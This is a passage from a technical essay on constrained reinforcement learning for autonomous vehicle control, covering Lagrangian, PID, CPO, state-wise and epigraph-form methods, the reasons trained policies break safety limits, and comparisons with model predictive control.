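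$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d,\qquad J(\pi)=\mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big],\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big].$$

A cap is easier to choose than a penalty because it has a plain meaning. If leaving the road has a cost of 1 and ends the run, a cap of $d=0.001$ allows about one such run in a thousand, ignoring discounting.

To solve the problem, most methods attach a price to the cost, the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, and look for the right price during training:

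$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \max_\pi\ J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big).$$

Training alternates between two updates. The first changes the network's parameters $\theta$ to increase reward minus priced cost. The second changes the price:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,(\nabla J-\lambda\nabla J_C),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\ \lambda+K_I\,(J_C-d)\}.$$

The step sizes are $\eta$ and $K_I$. In the corner example, $\lambda$ replaces the fixed 5, so the policy accepts a risk of up to $0.05/\lambda$. If the car leaves the road more often than the cap allows, $\lambda$ rises, and at $\lambda = 50$ the acceptable risk is 0.1%. Once the car is safer than the cap requires, $\lambda$ falls again, and the policy can use the spare margin to track more closely or drive faster.

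The usual Lagrangian method is PPO-Lagrangian, which builds on a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO raises the probability of actions that turn out better than average, but its objective stops increasing once an action's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, which Yang and colleagues set at 10%. PPO-Lagrangian scores an action by its advantage in reward minus $\lambda$ times its advantage in cost. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, train separate critics for reward and cost, because a single critic for the combined total would be out of date each time $\lambda$ changed.

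Controllers often use both weighted rewards and multipliers. In *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a simulated race car with reward weights of 0.6 for staying close to a precomputed racing line, 0.6 for matching a target speed, 0.3 for matching the line's heading and 0.2 for staying on the track. Each component lies between −1 and 1 before weighting, so leaving the track lowers the reward by at most 0.4 per step. For the last fifth of training, they replace the planned speed with the car's top speed to train the policy for a faster lap instead of for tracking a speed profile.

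Two multipliers cover stability, based on the yaw-rate and sideslip limits that Beal and Gerdes used in their stable-handling envelope. For yaw rate, Leng and colleagues define the remaining margin and its cost as

$$h=\frac{\mu g}{v}-|r|,\qquad c=\max\{-(\dot h+\alpha h),\,0\},$$

where $r$ is the yaw rate and $\alpha$ here is a chosen rate, not the heading error. The cost begins before the car reaches the limit, as soon as the margin shrinks faster than $\alpha h$. At 40 m/s on a dry road the limit is about 0.245 rad/s. If the car is turning at 0.2 rad/s and $\alpha$ is 1 per second, the policy incurs a cost once the yaw rate grows by more than 0.045 rad/s each second. Leng and colleagues cap the expected value of this cost, so the result is still a soft limit.

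Perfect training on a CMDP guarantees that the expected cost stays within the cap and that no other policy within the cap earns more reward. Because the cap applies to the average over drives, it does little to limit the cost of any single drive. If $d=1$ and each unsafe step costs 1, the policy can drive 99 times without fault and then spend 100 steps on the pavement in the hundredth drive, which is ten seconds at ten steps a second. Discounting also makes later violations count for less. With $\gamma=0.99$, a violation one minute into the drive counts for about 0.2% of an immediate one. Stooke and colleagues avoid the discounting problem in their experiments by capping the undiscounted total for each run.

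### Damping the multiplier

The multiplier, which sets the penalty for violations, always lags behind the policy's behaviour. If the policy starts breaking the limit more often than the cap allows, the multiplier rises until the violation rate falls back to the cap. The multiplier is then at its peak, so the penalty is too high and the policy becomes overcautious. The multiplier falls slowly until violations return, and the cycle repeats. According to Stooke and colleagues, proofs that the method converges rely on changing the multiplier more slowly than the policy, which allows many unsafe policies during training.

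Engineers know this behaviour from controllers that react only to accumulated past error. Stooke and colleagues pointed out that the multiplier update is exactly such a controller, with the excess cost as its error, and added the two missing terms of a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller:

$$\lambda=\max\{0,\ K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\,\partial\}.$$

Here $\Delta=J_C-d$ is the current excess, $I$ is the accumulated excess, and $\partial$ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. One of the paper's experiments uses $K_P=1$ and $K_I=0.01$. With these values, if the cost suddenly exceeds the cap by 10, the integral term adds 0.1 to the multiplier in the first update and the proportional term adds 10. The derivative term can raise the multiplier while the cost is still climbing towards the cap.

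The experiments used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move towards goals among hazards. With the integral term alone, the cost oscillated or overshot in most of the tasks. Adding the proportional term removed most of the oscillation and kept the reward high, and the derivative term prevented overshoot. A much larger integral gain $K_I$ also stopped the oscillation, but it made the multiplier swing between extremes and the robots earned less reward.

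A large multiplier causes another problem by making the policy update large, so Stooke and colleagues divide the whole objective by $1+\lambda$ to keep the step size steady. The correct multiplier also depends on units. If the designer multiplies every reward by 10, the multiplier and all the gains must grow tenfold to produce the same training. Stooke and colleagues therefore also tested a version that scales the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient.

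PID control changes the path of training but not the final guarantee, which is still a cap on expected cost. Later evidence is less favourable. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that PID's extra terms often do no better than the plain update in practice. In their own comparison, PID control only partly reduced the oscillation and often lowered the final reward.

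### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), aims to keep the policy close to the cap throughout training. It uses drives with the current policy to estimate how a small change to that policy would affect reward and cost. It then picks the change with the greatest estimated gain in reward among those that keep the estimated cost under the cap and stay inside a trust region, a limit on how far the new policy may differ from the old one. The trust region is necessary because the estimates use samples from the old policy only, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains. The estimates match the true value and slope at the old policy but become less reliable further from it.

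*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) applies the method to driving. It replaces the reward and risk functions with linear approximations and the trust region with a quadratic one, so each update is a convex problem that can be solved quickly.

In theory, each update has a bound on how far the new policy's expected cost can exceed the cap. As with any CMDP, the bound applies to an average over drives. The version with the strict proof would take very small steps, so the practical algorithm approximates it. If the policy is already over the cap and no small change brings it back, the algorithm needs a separate recovery step that only reduces cost. *CSPO* (2026) describes a newer variant, C-TRPO, which uses the constraint to shape the trust region itself, so that updates become more conservative near the cap. C-TRPO also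 needs a recovery step.

CPO's added complexity has not clearly improved results. Stooke and colleagues cite a comparison in Safety Gym in which simple Lagrangian methods performed as well as CPO or better.

### A multiplier for every state

A single multiplier puts the same price on risk everywhere. According to Zhang and colleagues, this tends to make a policy too cautious in safe situations and still unsafe in dangerous ones. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, object that a limit on the average lets individual situations be unsafe. They replace the number $\lambda$ with a neural network $\lambda(s)$ that outputs a price for each state:

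$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\ \min_\pi\ \mathbf{E}_s\big[-V^\pi(s)+\lambda(s)\,\big(V_C^\pi(s)-d\big)\big].$$

$V^\pi(s)$ is the value function, and $V_C^\pi(s)$ is the expected future cost from state $s$. Training raises the Lagrange multiplier in states where the expected cost is above $d$ and lowers it where it is below.

No policy can make every state safe. If a car that needs 40 m to stop is only 30 m from an obstacle, a collision is inevitable, so the constraint stays violated and the multiplier grows without limit. If the car is exactly 40 m away, only full braking is safe, and the multiplier settles at a positive value. Far from the obstacle, the constraint has no effect and the multiplier falls to zero. The trained multiplier network therefore also shows roughly which states can still be kept safe. Ma and colleagues treated any multiplier above 2 as infinite, a threshold they chose based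 on the scale of the rewards and costs.

In one of Ma and colleagues' simulated tasks, a car-like robot had to reach goals among obstacles, with unsafe actions limited to 10% of steps. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on average, at 9.8%, but exceeded it in 47 of 100 test runs. The policy with state-dependent multipliers exceeded it in 8, but earned about a third less reward. Ma and colleagues prove, under strong convexity assumptions, that their method should earn at least as much reward as one with an averaged constraint. They also prove that if every starting state can be made safe, a policy that meets their constraint also meets the averaged one. In that case, the best policy under their constraint can't earn more than the best under the averaged one, so the two theorems together imply equal reward.

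Perfect training here guarantees that the expected future cost is at most $d$ from every starting state that can be made safe. Ma and colleagues call this statewise safety, but it is weaker than a constraint that must hold at every moment. For example, a limit of 10% unsafe steps permits unsafe steps in every run.

Zhang and colleagues, in May 2026, set the stricter goal. They require $h(s_t)\le0$ at every step, where $h$ is positive in unsafe states, and collect all future steps into one function:

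$$F^\pi(s)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}[h(s_t)>0].$$

Each unsafe step adds a positive amount, so $F^\pi(s)\le0$ only if the car never enters an unsafe state. As before, a network outputs a multiplier for each state.

Multiplier networks oscillate even more than single multipliers, a weakness that Ma and colleagues acknowledged in their own method. When training raises the price in a dangerous state, the network also raises it in similar states that are safe. And as the policy changes, the car visits different states, so the network can forget the right price for a danger that the car no longer meets. Zhang and colleagues made two changes to counter this. They added a squared penalty with weight $\rho/2$, which acts immediately while the multiplier catches up. They also stopped nudging the multiplier network by gradient steps, and instead trained it to reproduce an explicit target:

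$$\lambda_{\text{new}}(s)=\max\{0,\ \lambda(s)+\rho F^\pi(s)\}.$$

The earlier example, with a faulty reference line 1 m beyond the road edge, shows why combining the multiplier with the squared penalty works. With $\rho=5$, the largest value Zhang and colleagues allowed, and the multiplier at zero, the squared penalty alone leaves the car 29 cm over the edge. The first update raises the multiplier to 1.43, and the next solution is 8 cm over. After another update it is 2 cm over. During training, the multiplier approaches 2, the smallest weight at which a linear penalty removes the violation completely, which the designer of an optimiser would otherwise have to guess.

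Zhang and colleagues prove that this method's multipliers converge and that any policy the training converges to is safe at every step and optimal. The proof assumes that the networks can represent any function exactly, that each round of training finds the best policy for the current multipliers, and that reward is concave and safety is convex in the policy. They say the proof needs the last assumption, but don't show that it holds for neural network policies.

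The experiments also used a looser constraint than the theory. Because $F^\pi$ is never negative, multipliers can never fall under the theory's strict limit. Zhang and colleagues relaxed the limit to $F^\pi\le0.1$ to avoid overcautious policies. This lets multipliers fall but also accepts, for example, a 10% chance of one unsafe step straight away. On eight simulated robot tasks, with five training runs each, their method had the best overall balance of reward and violations and oscillated less than the other Lagrangian methods. Around an obstacle, the learned multipliers rose with the robot's speed, which makes physical sense because a faster robot needs more distance to stop.

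*Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) brings state-wise constraints into the CPO family and aims to satisfy them with high probability. It keeps CPO's trust region and recovery step. After each update, it checks whether approximation errors have led to a violation and shortens the step if they have.

### A budget for tracking error

In *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, So and Fan (2023) use an adjustable upper limit on the task cost instead of a penalty weight on danger. Yang and colleagues adapted the method in November 2026 to follow a reference trajectory among obstacles.

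Let $V_l^\pi$ be the total tracking cost to the end of the drive, and $V_h^\pi$ the largest safety value $H$ over the same period, which is positive if the car breaks a limit. The aim is to minimise $V_l^\pi$ subject to $V_h^\pi\le0$. This is the same as finding the smallest budget $z$ for which some policy has both $V_l^\pi\le z$ and $V_h^\pi\le0$. Both conditions hold exactly when the larger of $V_h^\pi$ and $V_l^\pi-z$ is at most zero, so the problem becomes

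$$\min_z\ z\quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_\pi\ \max\{V_h^\pi,\ V_l^\pi-z\}\le0.$$

This is called the epigraph form, after the set of points on or above a function's graph. The inner problem optimises over policies and has no separate constraint, so reinforcement learning can be used for it. The outer problem is a search over a single number.

Suppose a car has stopped on the reference path and the policy has three options, with made-up costs. The last three columns give whichever is larger, the safety value or the tracking cost minus $z$.

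| Option | Tracking cost | Safety value | $z=0$ | $z=3$ | $z=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the path and collide | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Steer round the car | 3 | −0.1 | 3 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Stop well short and wait | 8 | −0.6 | 8 | 5 | −0.6 |

With no budget, the solution to the inner problem is the collision, and the outer search rejects that budget because the value, 0.4, is above zero. With a budget of 10, the car stops and waits, which is safe but tracks worse than necessary. The smallest budget that brings the value down to zero is 3, at which the car steers round the obstacle.

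In training, Yang and colleagues give the policy the budget as an extra input. Each simulated drive begins with some budget up to a maximum of 10, and every step uses part of it:

$$z_{k+1}=z_k-l_k,$$

where $l_k$ is the tracking cost at step $k$. The policy thus learns how to drive with many different budgets. On the road, a bisection search picks the budget afresh at every time step. It repeatedly halves the interval of possible budgets and uses the safety critic, the network that estimates $V_h$, to decide which half to keep. If no budget it tries looks safe, the search returns the largest, which puts the most emphasis on safety.

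The critic can be wrong, so Yang and colleagues add margins. They measure safety by how far the car's rectangular outline could grow before it touched an obstacle. In training, the car counts as unsafe if its outline could grow by less than 5%, and the search requires another 5% on top of that. For their test car, 2.63 m long and 1.65 m wide, the two margins total about 8 cm on each side and 13 cm at each end.

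The main advantage of the epigraph form is the size of the training updates. With a Lagrangian, the update follows a gradient of the form

$$\nabla V_l+\lambda\nabla V_h.$$

If $\lambda$ rises from 5 to 500, the safety part becomes a hundred times larger. When the cost counts only violations and the cap is zero, $\lambda$ can never fall, so the imbalance can only get worse. Dividing by $1+\lambda$, as Stooke and colleagues do, limits the total but shrinks the tracking part, which has only 1% of its original weight at $\lambda=99$. In the epigraph form, the gradient is $\nabla V_h$ when the safety term is larger and $\nabla V_l$ when the tracking term is larger. The budget disappears on differentiation because it is subtracted, not multiplied, so it affects which gradient the update follows but not the length of either.

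So and Fan also point out that a budget is easier to choose than a multiplier. A budget has the same units as the tracking cost, so a designer can estimate a sensible maximum, while a multiplier sets how much one quantity counts against another, and the two may be hard to compare.

Yang and colleagues compared the epigraph form with PPO-Lagrangian and a Lagrangian version of DDPG in simulated lane changes, overtaking and junctions. Gradients, tracking costs and the share of unsafe drives all fluctuated strongly with the two Lagrangian methods, while training with the epigraph form was smoother. Raising the epigraph form's maximum budget from 10 to 30 made little difference, but raising PPO-Lagrangian's initial multiplier from 4 to 6 worsened tracking without making the car much safer. However, they ran each method with only one random seed and did not test PID control or the augmented Lagrangian,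 which target the same instability.

If training succeeds perfectly and the outcome of each command is predictable, the policy stays within every limit at every step whenever that is possible, and has the lowest tracking cost of all policies that do. When other road users move unpredictably, the policy can satisfy the constraint and still risk a collision, because the safety critic estimates an expected value. For example, a 10% chance of a collision with $H=0.5$ and a 90% chance of passing with $H=-0.5$ average −0.4, which counts as safe. The constraint also stops applying when the reference trajectory ends, so a car that is heading for a wall at that point still satisfies it, unless the designer adds a condition on the final state like the terminal sets of MPC.

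Yang and colleagues also prove that the car converges to its reference, but only for the problem without safety constraints. The proof supports the claim that the car returns to the path after passing an obstacle. They rely on experiments, some with a real vehicle, to show that the car avoids the obstacle.

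## Why can a trained policy break the limits it was trained to keep?

Some violations come from the training objective itself, so even a perfectly trained policy would commit them. Others occur because training relies on estimated costs, a limited number of simulated drives and a multiplier that may never converge.

### Averages hide violations

A CMDP caps only the average over drives, so a policy can meet a cap of 25 unsafe steps per drive with none in nine drives and 250 in the tenth. This policy satisfies the constraint as the designer wrote it, so training has not failed.

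Ma and colleagues measured the effect on a Safety Gym task called Point-Button, in which a robot collects bonuses among obstacles and may take unsafe actions in at most 10% of steps. One baseline, TRPO-Lagrangian, adds a multiplier to trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO. It averaged 10.5%, close to the limit, but exceeded the limit in 52 of 100 test runs. During training, the expected costs of the sampled states were spread roughly evenly around the limit, so about half of them were above it.

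The average also covers different starting points. Ma and colleagues trained a policy for emergency braking at up to 5 m/s², using only combinations of speed and distance from which the car could still stop in time, so a perfect policy would never have crashed. They tested the policy, trained with a single multiplier, on a grid of 10,000 combinations. The starting points from which it avoided a collision poorly matched those from which a collision was avoidable.

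*Saute RL* (2022) reports the spread of safety costs during training on another Safety Gym task, Car Goal:

| Method | Mean cost | 90% of costs are at or below | 99% of costs are at or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| CPO | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| PID Lagrangian | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| CVaR, which limits the average of the worst cases | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
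| Sauté | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Of the three methods that cap the average, PID control had the lowest mean but the worst extremes. Sauté gives the policy the safety budget left in the current run as an extra input, so the policy can respond to how much has been used. Sauté did the task about as well as the other methods. These safety results come from training, so they don't show how the finished policies would behave.

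### The multiplier may not settle

Suppose a policy can choose between two behaviours. Driving fast earns a reward of 10 at a safety cost of 2, and driving cautiously earns 6 at no cost. The cap on expected cost is 1. With a multiplier $\lambda$, the fast behaviour is better whenever

$$10-2\lambda>6,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \lambda<2.$$

The unsafe behaviour scores highest when the penalty weight on cost is below 2, and the cautious one scores highest when it is above 2. The best permitted policy picks between them at random with equal probability, for an average reward of 8 and an average cost of 1. No weight makes this policy the only optimum, because at exactly 2 all mixtures of the two behaviours score the same.

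Suppose the cost cap is 1, the multiplier starts at 1.95, and each update changes it by 0.1 times the excess cost. At 1.95 the policy drives fast and its cost is 2, so the multiplier rises to 2.05. At 2.05 the policy drives cautiously and its cost is 0, so the multiplier returns to 1.95 and the cycle repeats. The average cost over training is 1, as required, but the final policy has a cost of either 2 or 0, depending on when training stops.

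*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can happen in a very simple task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the remaining time as possible in a third place between them. Training with fixed weights on the three places never produces the right policy, whatever the weights. Under a standard method that updates the policy and the multiplier together, the policy took about 8,000 training runs to change its behaviour after the multiplier passed the critical value. The multiplier kept growing in the meantime, so the swings became larger than in the two-behaviour example.

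The usual convergence proofs avoid the problem by covering a mixture of all the policies produced during training. To use the mixture, an engineer would have to store every network and draw one at random. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the guarantee then holds only on average over the draw, and any single network may far exceed the cap. In the two-behaviour example, if a manufacturer drew one network for each car, the fleet would meet the cap on average, but half the cars would be at twice the cap.

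Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose to keep updating the multiplier after training. The policy takes the multiplier as an input, and the multiplier rises during use whenever the agent falls behind on a requirement. They prove that the long-run average then meets every requirement with probability one, provided that some policy could meet them all with some margin. In a test with four regions to monitor, all 100 runs met the requirements. The method suits a quota of time in each region, where the agent can make up a shortfall later. It suits collision avoidance much less, because the car would drive more cautiously only after breaking the limit.

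Another remedy makes the policy respond gradually to the price. Lu and colleagues add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choices are. With a bonus of weight $\tau$, the best policy in the two-behaviour example drives fast with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(4-2\lambda)/\tau}}.$$

At $\lambda=2$ this gives a probability of exactly one half. With $\tau=1$, raising $\lambda$ to 2.1 lowers the probability only to 0.45, so the multiplier can settle at 2 and the final policy meets the cap. Lu and colleagues prove that their method's final policy comes within any chosen error of the best reward and of the cap. Halving the error takes about 11 times as many updates. Unlike most earlier proofs, theirs does not require training to start from every possible state, which for a car would include every kind of skid. But it covers only problems with a finite table of states and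 actions, or policies built in a simple way from fixed features. It does not cover neural networks in general, and the experiments used small problems.

Damping the multiplier can also stop the oscillation, but the policy may then earn less reward than the constraint allows. In an experiment in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), a standard method oscillated, so its final policy violated the constraint. PID control removed almost all the oscillation but left the policy far from the best permitted reward, while the paper's two methods came close to it.

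PID control also needs careful tuning, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that settings that work on one task rarely work on another. Its alternative method estimates the disturbance behind each change in cost and corrects the multiplier for it. The method also starts with the cap at the policy's current cost and lowers it smoothly to the real cap, which avoids a sudden jump in the penalty. On general benchmarks, it reduced the rate of violations by up to 74%. By design, however, the gradual cap allows violations early in training, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a road.

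### Discounting shrinks distant danger

Suppose a manoeuvre earns 2 now and makes a deduction of 5 unavoidable ten seconds later. The true total is −3. But with a discount factor of 0.99 per 0.1-second step, the deduction counts for only $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, of its full value. The discounted total is about +0.17, so a perfectly trained policy chooses the manoeuvre.

Discounting also distorts the cap. To turn their limit of 10% unsafe steps into a discounted cap, Ma and colleagues assumed that unsafe steps occur evenly through a run:

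$$d\approx\frac{0.1}{1-0.99}=10.$$

Ma and colleagues' runs had up to 1,000 steps. If the cap applies only from the start of a run, a policy that is unsafe for the first 11 steps exceeds it, although those steps are only 1.1% of the run. A policy that is safe for the first 230 steps and unsafe for the remaining 770 still meets the cap. In practice, they reduce this distortion by applying the constraint to states sampled throughout the run.

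A discount factor of 0.999 would raise the weight of an event 10 seconds ahead to 90%. The safety critic would then have to predict costs over a period about ten times as long, which is harder to do accurately.

### Errors in the learned safety value

A policy trained against a safety critic learns to choose commands that the critic rates as safe, so it tends to pick commands whose danger the critic underestimates. Suppose ten commands all have a true expected cost of 1, and the critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 0.54 on average. If the cap is 0.6, the policy will appear to satisfy it even though its true expected cost is 1.

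SAC-Lagrangian adds a multiplier to soft actor-critic (SAC) and learns from stored experience. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) lists biased value estimates as a weakness of SAC-Lagrangian and other methods that learn this way. PPO-Lagrangian learns from fresh experience collected with the current policy, which makes its updates more stable but needs more simulated driving.

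A common protection is to train two safety critics and use the higher estimate, as Zhang and colleagues do in their work on multiplier networks. In the example with ten commands, this raises the lowest estimate from 0.54 to about 0.8, which is still too low but enough to reveal the violation of a cap of 0.6. The second critic does not help if both make the same error, for instance because neither was trained on a particular kind of skid.

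### Too few dangerous examples

As a policy becomes safer, training produces fewer violations to learn from. If the cap is one violation in two thousand drives and the policy has one in a thousand, it is twice as dangerous as permitted. Yet a batch of 100 drives contains no violation about 90% of the time, and in those batches the measured cost is zero and the multiplier falls. When a violation does appear, the multiplier jumps. The updates are correct only when averaged over many batches, and the policy changes in the meantime.

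The same shortage makes a finished policy hard to check. Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints*, require a minimum confidence as well as a minimum probability of safety. They begin by treating every probability as equally likely and update this belief after each run. After $n$ runs without a violation, the confidence that the chance of a violation is at most $p$ is

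$$1-(1-p)^{n+1}.$$

Showing with 98% confidence that at most 15% of runs are unsafe takes 24 runs without a violation. Showing that at most one in a thousand is unsafe takes about 3,900, and at most one in a million about 3.9 million. A single violation raises the number of runs needed, and any further training changes the policy, so the count has to start again.

Belzner and Wirsing also use the confidence during training. Their method trains the policy only to reduce violations until the confidence is high enough, then gives reward increasing weight. In one test, an agent had to follow a moving particle closely without colliding with it too often. The requirement was 85% safe runs with 98% confidence, and the share of safe runs settled just above 85%. Separate tests at intervals during training showed growing confidence, but the method could still produce policies that broke the requirement,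 because following the particle closely conflicts with avoiding collisions.

Multiplier networks can also have problems in situations that were rare in training. Zhang and colleagues examined the multipliers that two such networks produced at speeds the robot had seldom reached in training. The network trained by ordinary gradient steps produced high multipliers almost everywhere, so they no longer distinguished obstacles from open space. The multipliers from their own network still did. A multiplier network can therefore extrapolate well, but two networks trained for the same purpose can differ greatly in conditions that were rare in training.

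### Rewards and costs that misstate the aim

If the reward or the safety cost measures the wrong thing, better training makes the policy better at pursuing it. A policy that crashes after training on one of the rewards that Knox and colleagues criticised may be doing what scores best under that reward.

A separate safety cost can be wrong in the same way. Suppose each 0.1 s step on the pavement adds 1 to the cost. Crossing 5 m of pavement at 5 m/s takes one second and adds 10, while crossing it at 10 m/s adds only 5. The faster crossing has the lower cost even though it is more dangerous to anyone on the pavement.

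The networks of Zhang and colleagues show this effect. As the robot's speed increased, the learned penalty rose around the obstacles but fell inside them, because a faster robot left them sooner. That is correct if safety is measured by counting unsafe steps, but a car does more harm in a collision at higher speed. Belzner and Wirsing note that the measure could depend on how serious a violation is. For driving, it would need to include quantities such as impact speed, and the designer would still have to decide how much worse one violation is than another.

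### Violation rates on general benchmarks

Safety Gym provided much of the early evidence. In the 2021 tests by Ma and colleagues, the limit was 10% unsafe steps. CPO averaged 13% on Point-Button, exceeding the limit in 73 of 100 test runs, and 17% on Car Goal, exceeding it in 77 of 100. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit in 66 runs on Point-Button.

More recent results on similar tasks still show frequent violations. *SB-TRPO* (2025) introduces a method for hard constraints and compares it with older ones on seven tasks. A safety probability of 1 is best:

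| Method | Safety probability, range over seven tasks | Safety probability on Car Goal | Safe reward on Car Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.45 to 0.86 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 to 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| CPO | 0.77 to 1.0 | 0.82 | −0.73 |
| SB-TRPO | 0.66 to 1.0 | 0.66 | 1.4 |

CPO was the safest of the four on Car Goal, but much of its safety came from not doing the task, since its reward was negative there and on four other tasks. SB-TRPO earned the most reward on Car Goal but was less safe than CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian. Results also varied widely between training runs. TRPO-Lagrangian's safety probability on one speed-limit task was 0.6 ± 0.5, which suggests that some runs produced a safe policy and others a very unsafe one.

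Policies trained only on recorded data can also exceed their limits. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares seven methods on two tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, with costs scaled so that 1 is the cap. When the task was to run in a circle, five of the seven exceeded the cap, with average costs from 1.24 to 3.37. A sixth had no cost but also no reward. Only the paper's own method, PLS, earned a reward and stayed below the cap, at 0.77. PLS uses another of the seven, CDT, to learn its policy. CDT on its own met the cap on the other task, with a cost of 0.90, but exceeded it on this one, with a cost of 2.23.

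In the May 2026 tests by Zhang and colleagues, PPO-style methods had trouble keeping to the constraint even on the simpler navigation tasks. On the harder button-pressing tasks, the older methods violated the constraints severely or were too cautious to do the tasks well.

These benchmark results show that training with a constraint often fails to produce a policy that satisfies it. The percentages are a poor guide to how often a car would leave its lane, because none of the benchmarks involves a road vehicle and their designers fill them with hazards.

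### Which causes state-wise methods remove

Defenders of learned control can reply that many of these failures come from capping an average, and that a state-wise constraint avoids them by applying the limit at each state. With a limit of zero, discounting also stops mattering, because even a heavily discounted violation exceeds the limit.

The experiments partly support this reply. On Point-Button, the state-dependent multipliers of Ma and colleagues exceeded the limit in 3 of 100 test runs, compared with 52 for TRPO-Lagrangian, and earned about 9% less reward. This is a large improvement on averaging, but it doesn't show that the policy would never break a limit, because the constraint still allowed some unsafe steps.

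When designers loosen the strict limit to make training work, discounting matters again. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Zhang and colleagues use, one violation that is certain to happen 230 steps ahead, or 23 seconds at ten steps a second, falls just within their tolerance of 0.1. A car can usually still avoid a danger that far away, and the discounted total rises as the danger approaches.

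Errors in the safety critic, missing examples of danger and badly chosen cost functions affect state-wise methods just as much. The theory requires safety in every state that can be made safe, but training applies the constraint only to sampled states. If no sample includes a wet bend with a stopped lorry beyond it, neither the policy nor the multiplier network has been trained on it. The multiplier may still oscillate, although the augmented Lagrangian reduces this.

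Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues (2024), in *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints*, rely less on learned penalty weights. They use a feasibility model to check whether a command still leaves some way to stay within the limits. One network learns to produce only commands that pass this check, and a second learns to choose among them. This worked better than Lagrangian methods on a robot arm with an exact model and on a path-planning task with an approximate one. But the policy may use a command that wrongly passes the check, and Theile and colleagues state that they do not aim to guarantee constraint satisfaction.

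## How do the two kinds of controller compare in simulation?

Researchers have to give an optimiser and a trained policy the same driving task to find out whether the optimiser would have stayed within a limit that the policy broke. Several teams have done this in simulation, but most measured tracking error or a weighted cost, and few tested situations where accurate tracking conflicts with a safety limit.

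### What a fair comparison needs

A difference in results reflects the type of controller only if both controllers have the same vehicle model, objective and information, and a similar amount of tuning.

When MPC predicts with the simulator's own equations and the policy trains in that simulator, neither has model mismatch. But if the team then changes the simulated car and retrains only the policy, MPC still uses the old equations. Part of the policy's advantage then comes from retraining on the changed car, and correcting MPC's model might have helped MPC just as much.

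Comparisons can also mislead when the controllers have different objectives. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Cornet (2020) tested a trained policy and MPC on a simulated circuit with the same target speeds. The policy completed a lap in 30.28 seconds and MPC in 32.26 seconds. But the policy was rewarded for distance covered along the track, so it cut the corners, while MPC had to follow the centre line. Judging by the average speeds, the policy drove about 4% less distance and only 2% faster, so most of its advantage came from being allowed a shorter route.

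MPC uses the whole path up to its horizon, while a policy uses only the inputs it is given, so the choice of inputs affects the comparison. The first policy that Sabaa and Emam trained received the curvature and reference speed only at the car's current position, and its root mean square lateral error was 0.459 m. When they added the values 5, 15 and 30 m ahead and trained again for the same number of steps, the error fell to 0.310 m.

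Tuning effort is the hardest condition to check. An MPC controller has a few weights and a horizon to choose, while a policy also depends on its reward, training schedule and random seed. Research teams have a reason to tune their proposed method more carefully than the baseline.

### Car following with one cost for both

An early study, *Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2019), came close to meeting these conditions with a simple task. Lin, McPhee and Azad simulated adaptive cruise control, in which a car keeps a gap of about one second behind the car in front. They trained the policy with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic method whose policy outputs one definite command for each state. The policy and the model predictive controller used the same three-variable model, 0.1-second time step and cost function, which gave equal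 weight to the gap error, the commanded acceleration and the jerk (the rate of change of acceleration). The main remaining difference was that the policy's training discounted later costs. As a benchmark, Lin and colleagues also optimised each whole drive in a single calculation.

Without model mismatch, the learned policy's average cost over 75 starting conditions was 5.8% above the benchmark, while MPC with a five-second horizon came within 0.1% of the benchmark. In a further simulation, another car cut in and left the gap 10 to 20 m too short. The policy had been trained only on gap errors of up to 5 m, and its cost rose to 17.2% above the benchmark. MPC's cost stayed level with the benchmark.

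MPC needed a long enough horizon to perform well. In one test, its cost was 2.2% above the benchmark with a horizon of 2.8 seconds, but almost 15 times the benchmark with 2.7 seconds. A comparison using only the shorter horizon could have made the learned controller look far better than MPC.

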